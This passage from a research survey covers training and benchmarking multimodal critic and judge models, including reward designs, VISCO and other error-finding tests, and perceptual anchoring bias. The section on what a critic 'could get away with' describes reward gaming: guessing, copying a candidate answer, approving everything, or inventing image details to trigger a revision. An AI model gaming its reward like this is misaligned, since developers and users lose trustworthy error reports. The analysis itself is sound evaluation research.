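A critic that relies on its own answer will carry any mistake in that answer into its judgement. If it misreads February's bar as Solution A does, it will prefer Solution A to a correct solution, and its explanation will sound well supported. Without an answer of its own, it might have investigated the two solutions' disagreement about February.

Xiong and colleagues found a strong statistical link between whether PhyCritic's own answer was right and whether its choice was right. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far two things depart from independence, was 51 after the warm-up and 162 after critic training. If the tests used the 225 benchmark pairs, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.85. Xiong and colleagues take this as support for solving before judging. But it also means that the critic adds little on questions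 it can't solve, because it seldom chooses correctly when its own answer is wrong. Critic training made this dependence stronger.

The link also doesn't show that the critic worked out its answer independently. PhyCritic's prompt includes both candidate answers before the instruction to solve the question. A critic could pick the more convincing candidate, repeat it as its own answer and then report that the two agree. Its answer and its choice would then always be right or wrong together. Kuang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in TIM-PRM by sending the question to a model that couldn't see the solution. PhyCritic could do the same by producing its answer before the candidates appear.

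Rewarding the critic's answer also requires an answer key. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method on open-ended questions, where a critic would be most useful.

### Rewarding a successful revision

A critic that chooses correctly still may not help anyone improve an answer. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the improvement itself, in the task of sarcasm detection. A solver decides whether a social media post with a picture is sarcastic. One such post might pair the words "what a perfect day" with a photo of a traffic jam in the rain. The critic reads the solver's reasoning, scores it 0, 1 or 2, and writes feedback. The solver then sees the feedback and writes a new analysis from scratch.

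The critic first learns by imitating a larger model's critiques and then trains by GRPO. Besides a point for correct format, it gets two rewards:

- **Verdict.** If the solver's first answer was right, the critic earns its score minus 1. If the answer was wrong, it earns 1 minus its score. A score of 2 therefore earns +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
- **Usefulness.** The critic earns +1 if the solver changes a wrong answer to the right one, −1 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

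The solver stays frozen while the critic trains, so the critic can't earn more simply because the solver has improved.

On the main test set, the solver had an F1 score of 81.1 before revision. Revising without a critic lowered its score to 75.9, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the benefit of feedback. Feedback from a critic trained only by imitation raised the score to 81.5, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 83.1. Most of the critic's benefit on this test therefore came from reinforcement learning. On posts from a different website, however, revision lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7. The usefulness reward added only a little on the main test set, where revised answers scored 82.6 without it and 82.2 without the verdict reward.

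Xu and colleagues give no reward for feedback that changes nothing, so that the critic won't learn to write generic comments. GRPO partly undoes this because it only compares critiques of the same first answer. When that answer is right, a harmless generic comment gets a reward of 0 and a harmful critique gets −1, so the generic comment scores above the group's average and becomes more probable. Rewarding every correct revision with 1 and every incorrect one with 0 would produce the same comparisons.

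### What a critic could get away with

None of these rewards depends directly on whether the critic's explanation is true. The table lists ways to earn each one without finding the error.

| What the reward requires | Where it is used | What a critic could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The right choice between two answers | LLaVA-Critic-R1 | Guess, or choose the answer that sounds better |
| The right choice and a right answer of its own | PhyCritic | Adopt one of the two answers as its own |
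| The right verdict on one answer | ProCrit | Approve nearly everything if the solver is usually right |
| A successful revision | ProCrit | Get the solver to change its answer for a false reason |

A critic is most likely to guess correctly when it has only two choices. If it guesses in all eight critiques, about four will be right, and GRPO will give each of those an advantage of +1. Training then makes their explanations more probable, even if they are bad. ViCrit's critic was very unlikely to succeed by luck, because it had to copy out one wrong phrase from a caption of about 200 words.

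In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models comparing text answers often chose the right one but gave a flawed critique. This happened in 26 percent of the cases where Gemini-2.5-Pro chose correctly, and in 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution, but its critique described both as factually correct and the better one as more clearly structured. A human reviewer had rejected the other account for historical errors. The paper proposes adding to the reward when a critique's main points match those of a human critique. This improved two small critics, but it requires people to write critiques first.

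A critic rewarded for its verdicts can do well by approving everything, a weakness that Kuang and colleagues had to correct for in TIM-PRM's training data. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) warns that a critic can also do well by guessing or following superficial patterns. Its critic marks errors with boxes on the image, which a program can check more easily than a written explanation.

Rewarding a critic only for the revision can distort its verdicts. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on text-only mathematics problems in *Critique-RL*. When they rewarded a correct revision, or improvement over the first answer, the critic became too cautious and left many errors uncorrected. When the reward was 1 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critic became too aggressive and spoiled more right answers. In each case, the critic got better at recognizing one kind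 of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other. Xi and colleagues solved this by rewarding correct verdicts first and adding the reward for revisions later. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) also found that both rewards together worked better than either alone for critics of generated web pages.

Success is weak evidence that the critic's explanation is true, as it was for the revisions MMC used to filter its critiques. It is especially weak in ProCrit's task, sarcasm detection, which has only two answers, so any critique that gets the solver to abandon a wrong answer also leads it to the right one. The critic could invent a detail in the photo and still earn the full reward. With the umbrella question, a critique that wrongly blamed the sum in Solution A would be less likely to succeed, because the solver would still have to find the right value for February.

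*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore sets stricter conditions for text-writing tasks. A critique earns credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the solver follows it, and the answer improves in the respect the critique addressed. For Solution A, this would mean checking that the critique named February's bar, that the solver then changed 40 to 30, and that the final answer was correct. A program could do that for a chart if it had the underlying data, but for most photographs someone would first have to establish what the picture shows.

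## How well do critics find errors in fixed sets of answers?

A critic can earn most training rewards without finding the error, so its developers need a separate test. In a fixed-set evaluation, the critic judges answers that people collected and labelled beforehand. All critics see the same answers, and testing a new critic takes little compute. Wang and colleagues, who built one such set, considered having the critic pick the best of several new answers instead. They point out that generating those answers would take most of the compute, and that the result would depend on the solver as well as the critic.

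### How VISCO scores a critique

VISCO, from 2024, tests verdicts, locations and explanations together. Wu and colleagues took its questions from 18 existing collections. Some need reasoning, mostly in mathematics and science, and others mainly test perception, such as checking whether there is a knife in the picture or counting the giraffes that are looking at the camera. Seven models of the time wrote the answers, each in at most five steps, so the errors are the models' own.

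The set has 1,645 answers, of which 502 are wrong, and 5,604 steps, of which 1,346 are wrong. Three computer science students labelled the steps of the faulty solutions, and each of them explained every wrong step. Their labels agreed fairly well before they settled their differences by discussion. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65.)

VISCO uses the F1 score for finding errors, which is

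F1 = 2 · (real errors reported) / (all errors reported + all real errors).

Suppose a set contains 10 wrong steps. A critic reports 8 steps as wrong, and 6 of them really are. Its step score is 2 · 6 / (8 + 10), or 0.67. The explanation score uses the same formula but counts a reported error only if the critic also explains it correctly. If the critic does this for 3 of the 6, it scores 2 · 3 / 18, or 0.33. There is also an answer score, for verdicts on the final answers. If that is 0.75, the overall score, called VISCore, is the geometric mean of the three:

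VISCore = (0.75 · 0.67 · 0.33)^(1/3) = 0.55.

An ordinary average would be 0.58, and the gap between it and VISCore widens when one score is very low. Wu and colleagues wanted to penalize critics that guess the verdict, so a critic that never explained an error correctly would get a VISCore of zero, however good its verdicts were. In a check on 200 items, annotators chose the better of two critiques, and VISCore matched their choices more closely than the ordinary average did (a correlation of 0.58 against 0.42).

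### What critics scored in 2024

The table gives the scores in percent. The last row shows calculated scores for a critic that rejects every answer and every step without explaining why.

| Critic | Answers | Steps | Explanations | VISCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 100.0 | 90.6 | 71.4 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 57.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 61.8 | 58.1 | 37.6 | 51.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 55.6 | 51.2 | 32.0 | 45.0 |
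| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 53.9 | 50.9 | 28.2 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 47.1 | 42.0 | 22.2 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 32.0 | 28.7 | 8.8 | 20.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 14.5 | 14.9 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Rejecting everything | 46.8 | 38.7 | 0 | 0 |

The human score is too high because it comes from one of the trained annotators, who had the correct answers at hand while judging 265 of the answers. This explains the perfect score in the first column. Even so, the annotator's explanations scored only 71.4 for matching the reference explanations, so 100 isn't a realistic target there. GPT-4o's explanation score was a little over half the human one. GPT-4o also judged which explanations were correct, agreeing with a manual check in 80 of 100 cases, so a preference for its own phrasing could have raised its score slightly.

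Training as a critic helped. At both sizes, LLaVA-Critic did clearly better than LLaVA-OneVision, its starting model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models needed about 70 billion parameters to critique better than chance. They define chance as a coin toss, which scores about 38 on answers and 32 on steps. Rejecting everything scores higher because it catches every error. Compared with that baseline, most of the large open models had hardly any skill at judging answers. Llama-3.2-90B scored 46.8, exactly what it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

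### Whether the critiques helped to correct answers

Wu and colleagues also had models revise the answers with the help of a critique. They measured the share of wrong answers that became right (the positive correction ratio) and the share of right answers that became wrong (the negative correction ratio). The correction gain is the positive ratio minus the negative one, so a model can't do well just by changing all its answers.

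| Model revising the answers | Gain with human critiques | Gain with its own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

Models from 2024 could correct most wrong answers when a person told them what was wrong, but their own critiques helped far less and sometimes made the results worse. Wu and colleagues infer that the bottleneck was critique rather than correction.

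Part of the human advantage comes from the verdicts alone. With a correct verdict, the model can leave right answers unchanged, and on a yes-or-no question it can also infer the right answer when its own was wrong. Human critiques worked better when they also included step labels and explanations. Adding the same kind of detail to the models' own critiques didn't reliably help and sometimes made the revisions worse, presumably because much of it was false.

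A positive gain doesn't guarantee that accuracy improves, because the gain weights the positive and negative ratios equally and VISCO has more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. A model that repaired 30 percent of the 502 wrong answers and spoiled 15 percent of the 1,143 right ones would have a gain of +15, but it would repair about 151 answers and spoil about 171. On this set, revision raises accuracy only if the positive ratio is at least 2.3 times the negative one.

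### Three common failures

Wu and colleagues found that critics had more trouble with perception than with reasoning. GPT-4o's VISCore was 55.7 on reasoning tasks and 46.8 on perception tasks, while the human expert scored higher on perception (88.5) than on reasoning (84.6). Misperception also caused many of the critics' mistakes on reasoning tasks. In 100 examples reviewed by hand, Wu and colleagues traced 38 percent of these mistakes to perception alone and another 22 percent to a mixture of perception and reasoning.

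Critics also marked too few answers as wrong. About 31 percent of the answers were wrong, but GPT-4o rejected only 24 percent, InternVL2-8B 14 percent and LLaVA-1.6-34B 6 percent. A likely cause is that the examples used to train general models mostly show an assistant agreeing with the user.

When critics did find an error, they tended to treat the later steps as wrong too. In one example, a critic correctly rejected step 4 of a solution but also rejected step 5, which was correct and relied only on step 3. To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues inserted an error into the middle sentence of correct solutions without changing the rest. The critics then rejected many more of the other steps, especially those after the error, although these were all still correct.

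This failure partly offsets the reluctance to reject steps, so a critic's overall rejection rate can look reasonable even when it rejects the wrong steps. In the umbrella question, suppose a solver misread February's bar but then worked out from the chart that April's bar is 60 higher than January's. A critic that assumed the misreading had spread would tell the solver to change this correct statement.

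### Looking back at the image

To reduce the failures with perception and reluctance, Wu and colleagues proposed a procedure called LookBack, which needs no training:

1. **Ask.** The model goes through the solution and turns each piece of information into a question, such as whether the toilet is directly behind the cat. It adds the original question to the list.
2. **Look.** It answers each question from the image, without the solution in front of it.
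3. **Judge.** It writes the critique with the solution, the questions and its answers in view.

This anticipates the questions that TIM-PRM later learned to ask, except that a LookBack question can contain the solver's claim.

| Critic | VISCore | With LookBack | Answers rejected | With LookBack | Correction gain | With LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 23.3 | 30.7 | 14% | 32% | 5.5 | 11.7 |
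| InternVL2-26B | 25.2 | 38.7 | 11% | 31% | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 45.0 | 55.5 | 24% | 34% | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 57.7 | 24% | 33% | 28.8 | 34.9 |

The improvement averaged about 13 points on perception tasks and 7 on reasoning tasks. A larger gain on perception is expected because the method checks facts against the picture. Some of the improvement may come from critics rejecting more answers, which raises F1 when a critic has been too lenient. That can't be the whole explanation, because the corrections improved as well. LookBack sometimes failed when its questions left out context. In a problem with four images, it asked about "the blue car" without specifying the one in the first image.

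### Marking every step

VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2025, has longer solutions than VISCO and requires critics only to mark each step. Its 2,866 solutions average 9.4 steps and come from GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, QvQ-72B-Preview and InternVL2.5-78B. The questions are mostly mathematical. Human annotators labelled 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral, which means they contain no reasoning or add nothing. Neutral steps don't count towards the scores, and about 32 percent of the remaining steps are incorrect. The annotators could skip questions they didn't understand, so the set probably lacks some of the hardest ones.

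The score is macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding incorrect steps and one for recognizing correct ones. Both are needed because a critic can score well on correct steps just by approving most steps. InternVL2.5-8B did this, scoring 76.8 on correct steps but only 19.2 on incorrect ones, for a macro F1 of 48.0. A critic that rejected the right proportion of steps but chose them at random would get 50.

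| Critic | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| VRPRM | 69.2 |
| EVPV | 67.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.1 |
| VisualPRM | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 |
| Approving every step (calculated) | 40.6 |

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) report the highest score in the October 2026 version of *VRPRM*. Their eight-billion-parameter critic writes one analysis of the whole solution and then marks each step with a 0 or a 1. They trained it on VisualPRM's data but kept only the clearer labels, counting a step as correct if at least 75 percent of the continuations succeeded and as wrong if at most 12.5 percent did.

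Fine-tuning on 5,592 such labels, along with analyses by a larger model, brought the critic's score to 66.8. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 more solutions, with a reward based on macro F1, raised it to 69.2. When Chen and colleagues used the same 40,000 solutions for more fine-tuning instead, the score fell to 61.2. The final critic's score dropped to 65.5 when it did not write the analysis.

The best score has risen by about seven points since VisualPRM, to 69. The general models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, so a critic at the end of 2026 could score higher. There is no human score for comparison, so it is hard to say how close 69 is to the ceiling. Models from 2024 wrote all the solutions, so a high score doesn't show that a critic can find newer models' mistakes, which may be rarer and less obvious.

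### Why small differences in these scores mean little

A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the step passes if that probability is above a chosen threshold. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the threshold that gives each model its best overall F1. If a developer picks the threshold on the test steps themselves, the score will be slightly too high. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) approves a step if a plus is more probable than a minus. For VisualPRM, Chen and colleagues used its official threshold of 0.85.

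VisualPRM probably needs such a high threshold because errors are much rarer in its training data than in the test. A model trained on such data learns to rate steps as likely to be correct, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss many errors.

The prompt used to ask for the verdict can matter even more. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the model that was trained to become VRPRM, scored 42.5 before that training, hardly better than approving every step. Kuang and colleagues measured 61.1 for a Qwen3-VL model of the same size with a different prompt. They may have used another variant, but a difference of almost 19 points is still a reason for caution when comparing scores from different papers.

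The probability a critic assigns to a step can also be a misleading measure of its confidence. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these probabilities with how often a solver succeeded when it continued from the step. With standard training, the average gap on four benchmarks was about 26 percentage points. The critics overestimated the solver's chances, especially when it was weaker than the one used to label the training data. Qiao and colleagues reduced the gap to 19 points by combining several estimates and giving more weight to the lower ones. However, they tested how well critics predict success, which is different from judging whether a step is true.

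### Grading the written critique

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests written critiques on a wider range of material, using 4,471 answers from models of different sizes across more than 500 tasks. The critic judges whether an answer is right and explains its judgement. In separate parts of the test, it suggests improvements to a weak answer or chooses the better of two.

Few people could judge answers on so many subjects, so GPT-4o labeled the collected answers, with access to the correct answer to each question. It also wrote a reference critique of each collected answer. GPT-4.1 then graded the critics' critiques from 0 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8.

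| Critic | Correct verdicts | Grade for the critique |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.5% | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.4% | 6.9 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 83.1% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.9% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7% | 4.8 |

The small Qwen model's verdicts were only about five points less accurate than GPT-4o's, but its critiques got much lower grades. As in VISCO, a critic can often tell that something is wrong without being able to explain it.

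The grades also seem to reflect style. The two larger Qwen models were equally good at verdicts, yet the smaller one got a much higher grade. Three models in the table scored above the reference, even though GPT-4o had the correct answers when it wrote the reference and they did not. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher grades, which could account for both results. Critics did worst on answers of medium quality, perhaps because such answers are mostly right and contain a mistake that is easy to miss.

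### Testing one kind of error at a time

VLRMBench breaks the job into smaller parts. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VLRMBench*, started with 1,000 solutions by QVQ-72B-preview, which three doctoral volunteers checked and corrected. They chose questions that a small model couldn't answer with or without the image. From these solutions they made 12,634 test questions in 12 tasks:

- In eight tasks, the critic marks the steps that contain a particular flaw. The flaw can be a general error, an object that isn't in the image, a wrong colour or size, a wrong position, a slip in a number or symbol, a mix-up between two images, or needless repetition. One task adds phrases such as "without a doubt" to the wrong steps to see whether confident language misleads the critic.
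- In two tasks, the critic compares solutions or predicts from the first few steps whether the final answer will be right.
- In the last two, it explains an error or corrects it.

In March 2025, GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 62.4 on the eight marking tasks. It averaged 66.3 percent on the two outcome tasks, with 76.0 percent for predicting the final answer and about 57 percent for comparing solutions, where guessing would give 50. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better than GPT-4o at explaining and correcting errors, so a model that is good at one part of critiquing isn't necessarily good at the others.

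GPT-4o inserted the general errors, and Ruan and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on them, so the errors could have been easier or harder for GPT-4o to find than for other models. Every solution in the marking task for general errors contains at least one error, so the task can't test whether a critic would mark errors in a correct solution.

### Naming the type of error

In MMErroR (2026), the critic is given a faulty chain of thought and must identify which of four types of error it contains, but not where the error is. Shi and colleagues took the questions from five existing collections in fields ranging from physics to biology. They tested each model twice, once with a prompt stating that there was an error and once with the added option of answering that there was none.

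| Critic | Correct type when told there is an error | Correct type when "no error" is an option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 66.65% | 61.39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.30% | 58.54% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 61.04% | 55.18% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.19% | 51.63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 59.29% | 50.43% |

Human experts scored between 76 and 90 percent when told there was an error. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this table, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller.

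Errors in applying knowledge make up 44.1 percent of the set, so a model that always chose this type would score 44.1 percent. That is a better baseline than guessing among the four types, which gives about 23 percent. Three of the twelve models scored below 44.1 percent: LLaMA-4-Scout (39.1), LLaMA-4-Maverick (39.5) and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct (43.0).

The two columns also show that newer models were still somewhat reluctant to report errors. Every chain contains an error, so a model that ignored the "no error" option would lose nothing, but the models in the table scored five to nine points lower when they had it. Because the set has no error-free chains, the results can't show how often these models would report an error that wasn't there. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the set as a stress test.

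### Four different skills

Gemini-2.5-Pro found 45 percent of the wrong phrases in ViCrit-Bench, had a macro F1 of 67 on VisualProcessBench, and gave the right verdict on 87 percent of the answers in MM-CRITIC. These figures are compatible because the tests measure different things.

| Test | Errors | Finding the step | Naming the type | Explaining the error | Leaving sound answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
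| VISCO | Natural | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| VisualProcessBench | Natural | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MM-CRITIC | Natural | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| VLRMBench | Inserted | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly |
| MMErroR | Inserted | No | Yes | No | No |

For Solution A, VisualProcessBench would credit a critic for rejecting the step that gives February's bar as 40, even if the critic read the bar as 50. MMErroR would credit it for classifying the error as perceptual, even if it concluded that the solver had misread April's bar. Only an explanation shows whether the critic read February's bar as 30. All three tests that require an explanation use other models for some or all of their labels or grading.

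VISCO's annotators found that a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests this case by inserting one error into a solution while keeping its final answer correct. A judge then has to pick the original solution over the altered one, which requires examining the steps because both final answers are correct. But the setup guarantees that one of the two solutions is better, and a critic of a single answer has no such information.

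### How the share of wrong answers changes the score

A critic's precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, depends on how many of the answers are wrong. GPT-4o's results in VISCO imply that it caught about 56 percent of the wrong answers and rejected about 10 percent of the right ones. To illustrate, we can give 1,000 answers from solvers of different quality to a slightly better critic, one that catches 60 percent of the wrong answers and also rejects 10 percent of the right ones.

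| Wrong answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 for rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% | 71 | 67 |
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 72% | 65 | 46 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 48 | 18 |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% | 18 | 4 |

The critic is equally good in every row, but its precision depends on how many answers are wrong. With 300 wrong answers, about the same share as in VISCO, 72 percent of the answers it flags are actually wrong. With a solver that is right 98 percent of the time, about 89 percent of its flags are false alarms. To keep its precision at 72 percent with that solver, the critic would have to flag only about 0.5 percent of the right answers instead of 10 percent. Its precision might be even lower in practice than in the last row, because the few errors a good solver makes are likely to be harder to catch.

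Macro F1 also depends on the share of wrong answers in the test. The same critic's score would fall from 76 with 300 wrong answers to 56 with 20 wrong answers. Scores from tests with different shares of errors are therefore not comparable, even if they use the same formula.

ProcessBench, a test for text-only solutions, avoids this problem. Its score, as described in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), is the harmonic mean of how often a critic finds the first mistake in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a sound one. If rejecting a faulty answer counted as finding its first mistake, the critic above would score 72 in every row, because its rates of 60 and 90 percent don't change. This is a fairer way to compare critics, but anyone using a critic still needs to know roughly how often the solver is wrong.

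False alarms are more likely in long solutions. A critic that wrongly rejects only 5 percent of sound steps will, if its mistakes are independent, find fault with about 37 percent of sound nine-step solutions. Its false alarm rate would look low on a test that scores each step separately, but a person who checks every complaint would have to reread more than a third of the correct solutions.

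## Why do critics overlook errors that are visible in the image?

Benchmark scores show how many errors critics miss, but not why. Suppose a critic approves Solution A, which puts February's bar at 40 when it is actually at 30. The critic may have misread the bar too. It may read the bar correctly when asked, but rely on the solver's text when it judges. It may tend to approve whatever it receives, or it may notice the misreading and leave it out of its verdict. In 2026, several groups ran experiments that changed one thing at a time and recorded whether the verdict changed. The evidence is strongest for misreading the image and relying on the solver's text. A tendency to approve explains less, because some models reject too much.

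### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested judges by damaging good answers. They took 600 questions about images from seven benchmarks and had Gemini-3.1-Pro write the answers, which people then reviewed. The same model inserted a flaw of a specified kind into each answer, and annotators kept the flaws that deserved a lower score. This produced 1,253 flawed answers with 18 types of flaw in four groups:

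- **Visual grounding (500 answers).** The answer names a wrong object, attribute or position, or adds or omits a detail. In one example, a cupcake's rainbow sprinkles become chocolate sprinkles.
- **Visual reasoning (388).** The answer gives a wrong number, misreads a chart or reverses cause and effect.
- **Long-form text (187).** Part of a longer text conflicts with the scene or its mood, or drifts off the subject.
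- **Semantic interpretation (178).** The answer contradicts itself or gets the cultural context wrong, for example by calling a kimono a sari.

Four models judged these answers in three ways. In scoring, the judge grades the original and the flawed answer separately, and it misses the flaw if both get the same score. In comparison, the judge is given both answers, and it misses the flaw if it does not pick the original. In scoring with a reference, the judge grades the flawed answer with the original as a reference answer, and it misses the flaw if it gives a perfect score. The table shows the percentage of flaws missed.

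| Method | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Scoring on several criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Comparison | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Comparison on several criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Scoring with a reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

Comparison did best, and Khan and colleagues recommend it. One likely reason is that the judge only has to check where two nearly identical answers differ, such as whether the sprinkles are rainbow or chocolate. The judges could therefore see many of the details they missed when scoring. But a critic of a single answer has no correct version beside it, so the scoring rows better reflect its situation. More reasoning reduced misses in scoring but tended to increase them in comparison.

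A control in the same study makes the miss rates look less informative. Khan and colleagues also collected 473 harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which should not affect the score. With simple scoring, Claude-Opus-4.6 changed its score for 58 percent of the flawed answers and 57 percent of the harmless ones. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the figures were 68 and 57 percent. Much of the apparent detection may therefore be sensitivity to wording. Using several criteria lowered GPT-5.4's miss rate, but its scores then changed for about 72 percent of both flawed and harmless answers, perhaps because more scores give more chances for one to change. In comparisons, only 12 to 23 percent of the harmless changes left the verdict unaffected.

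Some of the misses are also defensible. In 174 of the flawed answers, the change makes the answer vaguer or less complete, such as "vehicle" instead of "Tesla", without making it false.

### Reading the image correctly and still approving a misreading

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate poor vision from reliance on the text. They define perceptual judgement bias as a judge's failure to penalize an answer whose claims contradict the image. In terms of scores, the bias shows when

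score(answer with a misreading) ≥ score(correct answer).

A critic can overlook a visible error in two ways. It may misperceive the image, or it may perceive the image correctly when asked directly but fail to use that perception when judging an answer. Park and colleagues call the second failure "response anchoring" because the critic bases its decision on the description in the answer.

To tell these apart, researchers gave each judge a correct answer and a version with only a visual detail changed, and also asked it the visual question directly. If a judge preferred Solution A to a correct solution but could say that February's bar stands at 30, its mistake would count as anchoring. The table gives the percentage of cases. Perception-Judge is the small judge model Flex-Judge after the training described below.

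| Judge | Preferred the correct answer | Wrong, and misread the image | Wrong, but read the image correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

More than half of the two untrained judges' mistakes were cases of anchoring, which better vision alone might not have prevented. This share is approximate because a direct question tells the judge where to look, and a correct reply can be a lucky guess. In some cases, the judge may never have looked at the relevant detail while comparing the answers. Kuang and colleagues' analysis of VisualPRM found many missed misreadings but couldn't distinguish these causes.

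The judges also did better when an answer combined a misreading with bad reasoning, which a judge can reject without looking at the image. They chose the correct answer more than 80 percent of the time in those cases, but their accuracy fell by over ten points when the misreading was the only flaw.

Detail in an answer can also mislead a judge model. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges often favoured the more informative answer even when it conflicted with the image and they could identify the correct answer. In one test, making the answers equally long reduced this bias in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 52.9 to 40.2 percent, so length explained only part of it. The bias was stronger when the judges had no image, which suggests that they made some use of the image when they had it.

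### Training a judge to penalize misreadings

To remedy this, Park and colleagues had a model write two worse versions of each correct answer from an existing collection. One version changes a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, but keeps the reasoning intact. The other contains both a visual error and bad reasoning. An automatic check removed cases where the intended detail hadn't changed, which left about 3,000 sets of three answers.

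For the umbrella question, a set could contain a correct solution, Solution A, and a version of Solution A that also adds 20 and 40 incorrectly. The judge has to rank them in that order. Training uses GRPO, and the reward is zero if the output has the wrong format. Otherwise, Park and colleagues base it on the distance between the judge's ranking and the right one. Their values amount to

reward = (number of pairs in the right order) / 3.

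The judge therefore gets 1 for the right ranking, 2/3 if it swaps the correct solution and Solution A, and 0 if it reverses the whole order.

A judge could earn much of this reward without looking at the image. A judge that always ranked the badly reasoned answer last and guessed the order of the other two would average 5/6, compared with 1/2 for a random ranking.

Training raised Flex-Judge's accuracy on the test of perceptual bias from 76.6 to 85.7 percent. Cases of anchoring fell from 14.1 to 7.6 percent, while misreadings of the image fell less, from 9.4 to 6.7 percent. So most of the improvement came from cases where the judge could already answer the visual question. Because the test errors resemble those used in training, the gain on natural errors could be smaller.

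The gains were modest on a broader benchmark that compares judges with human ratings. The correlation with human scores, averaged equally over the benchmark's 14 task sets, rose from 0.30 to 0.35 for Flex-Judge and from 0.36 to 0.38 for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. Park and colleagues list higher overall figures, 0.47 and 0.46, and describe their method as comparable to GPT-4o, which has 0.44, but only GPT-4o's figure is an equal average over the sets.

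The answers with inserted misreadings also contributed little to this broader result. In an ablation with 10,000 training examples, training on ordinary preference pairs raised Flex-Judge's overall correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Replacing these with pairs containing inserted misreadings raised it only to 0.458, and the ranking reward brought it to 0.476. The ablation doesn't include the test of perceptual bias, where the inserted misreadings may have mattered more.

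### The same scene, shown differently

A judge that bases its verdict on what happened in a scene should give the same verdict however the scene looks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tested this in simple simulated worlds where an agent moves around a grid, picks up keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal. The judge decides from selected frames whether the agent succeeded, and the simulator provides the true outcome.

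Zhang and colleagues changed the presentation but not the events by reversing the order of the frames, adding mild noise, or adjusting the colours and contrast. The table combines results from ten models, with 1,080 matched comparisons for each change.

| Change | Verdicts that switched between right and wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed frames | 21.1% | −4.1 points |
| Mild noise | 12.4% | +1.5 points |
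| Different visual style | 9.4% | +0.8 points |

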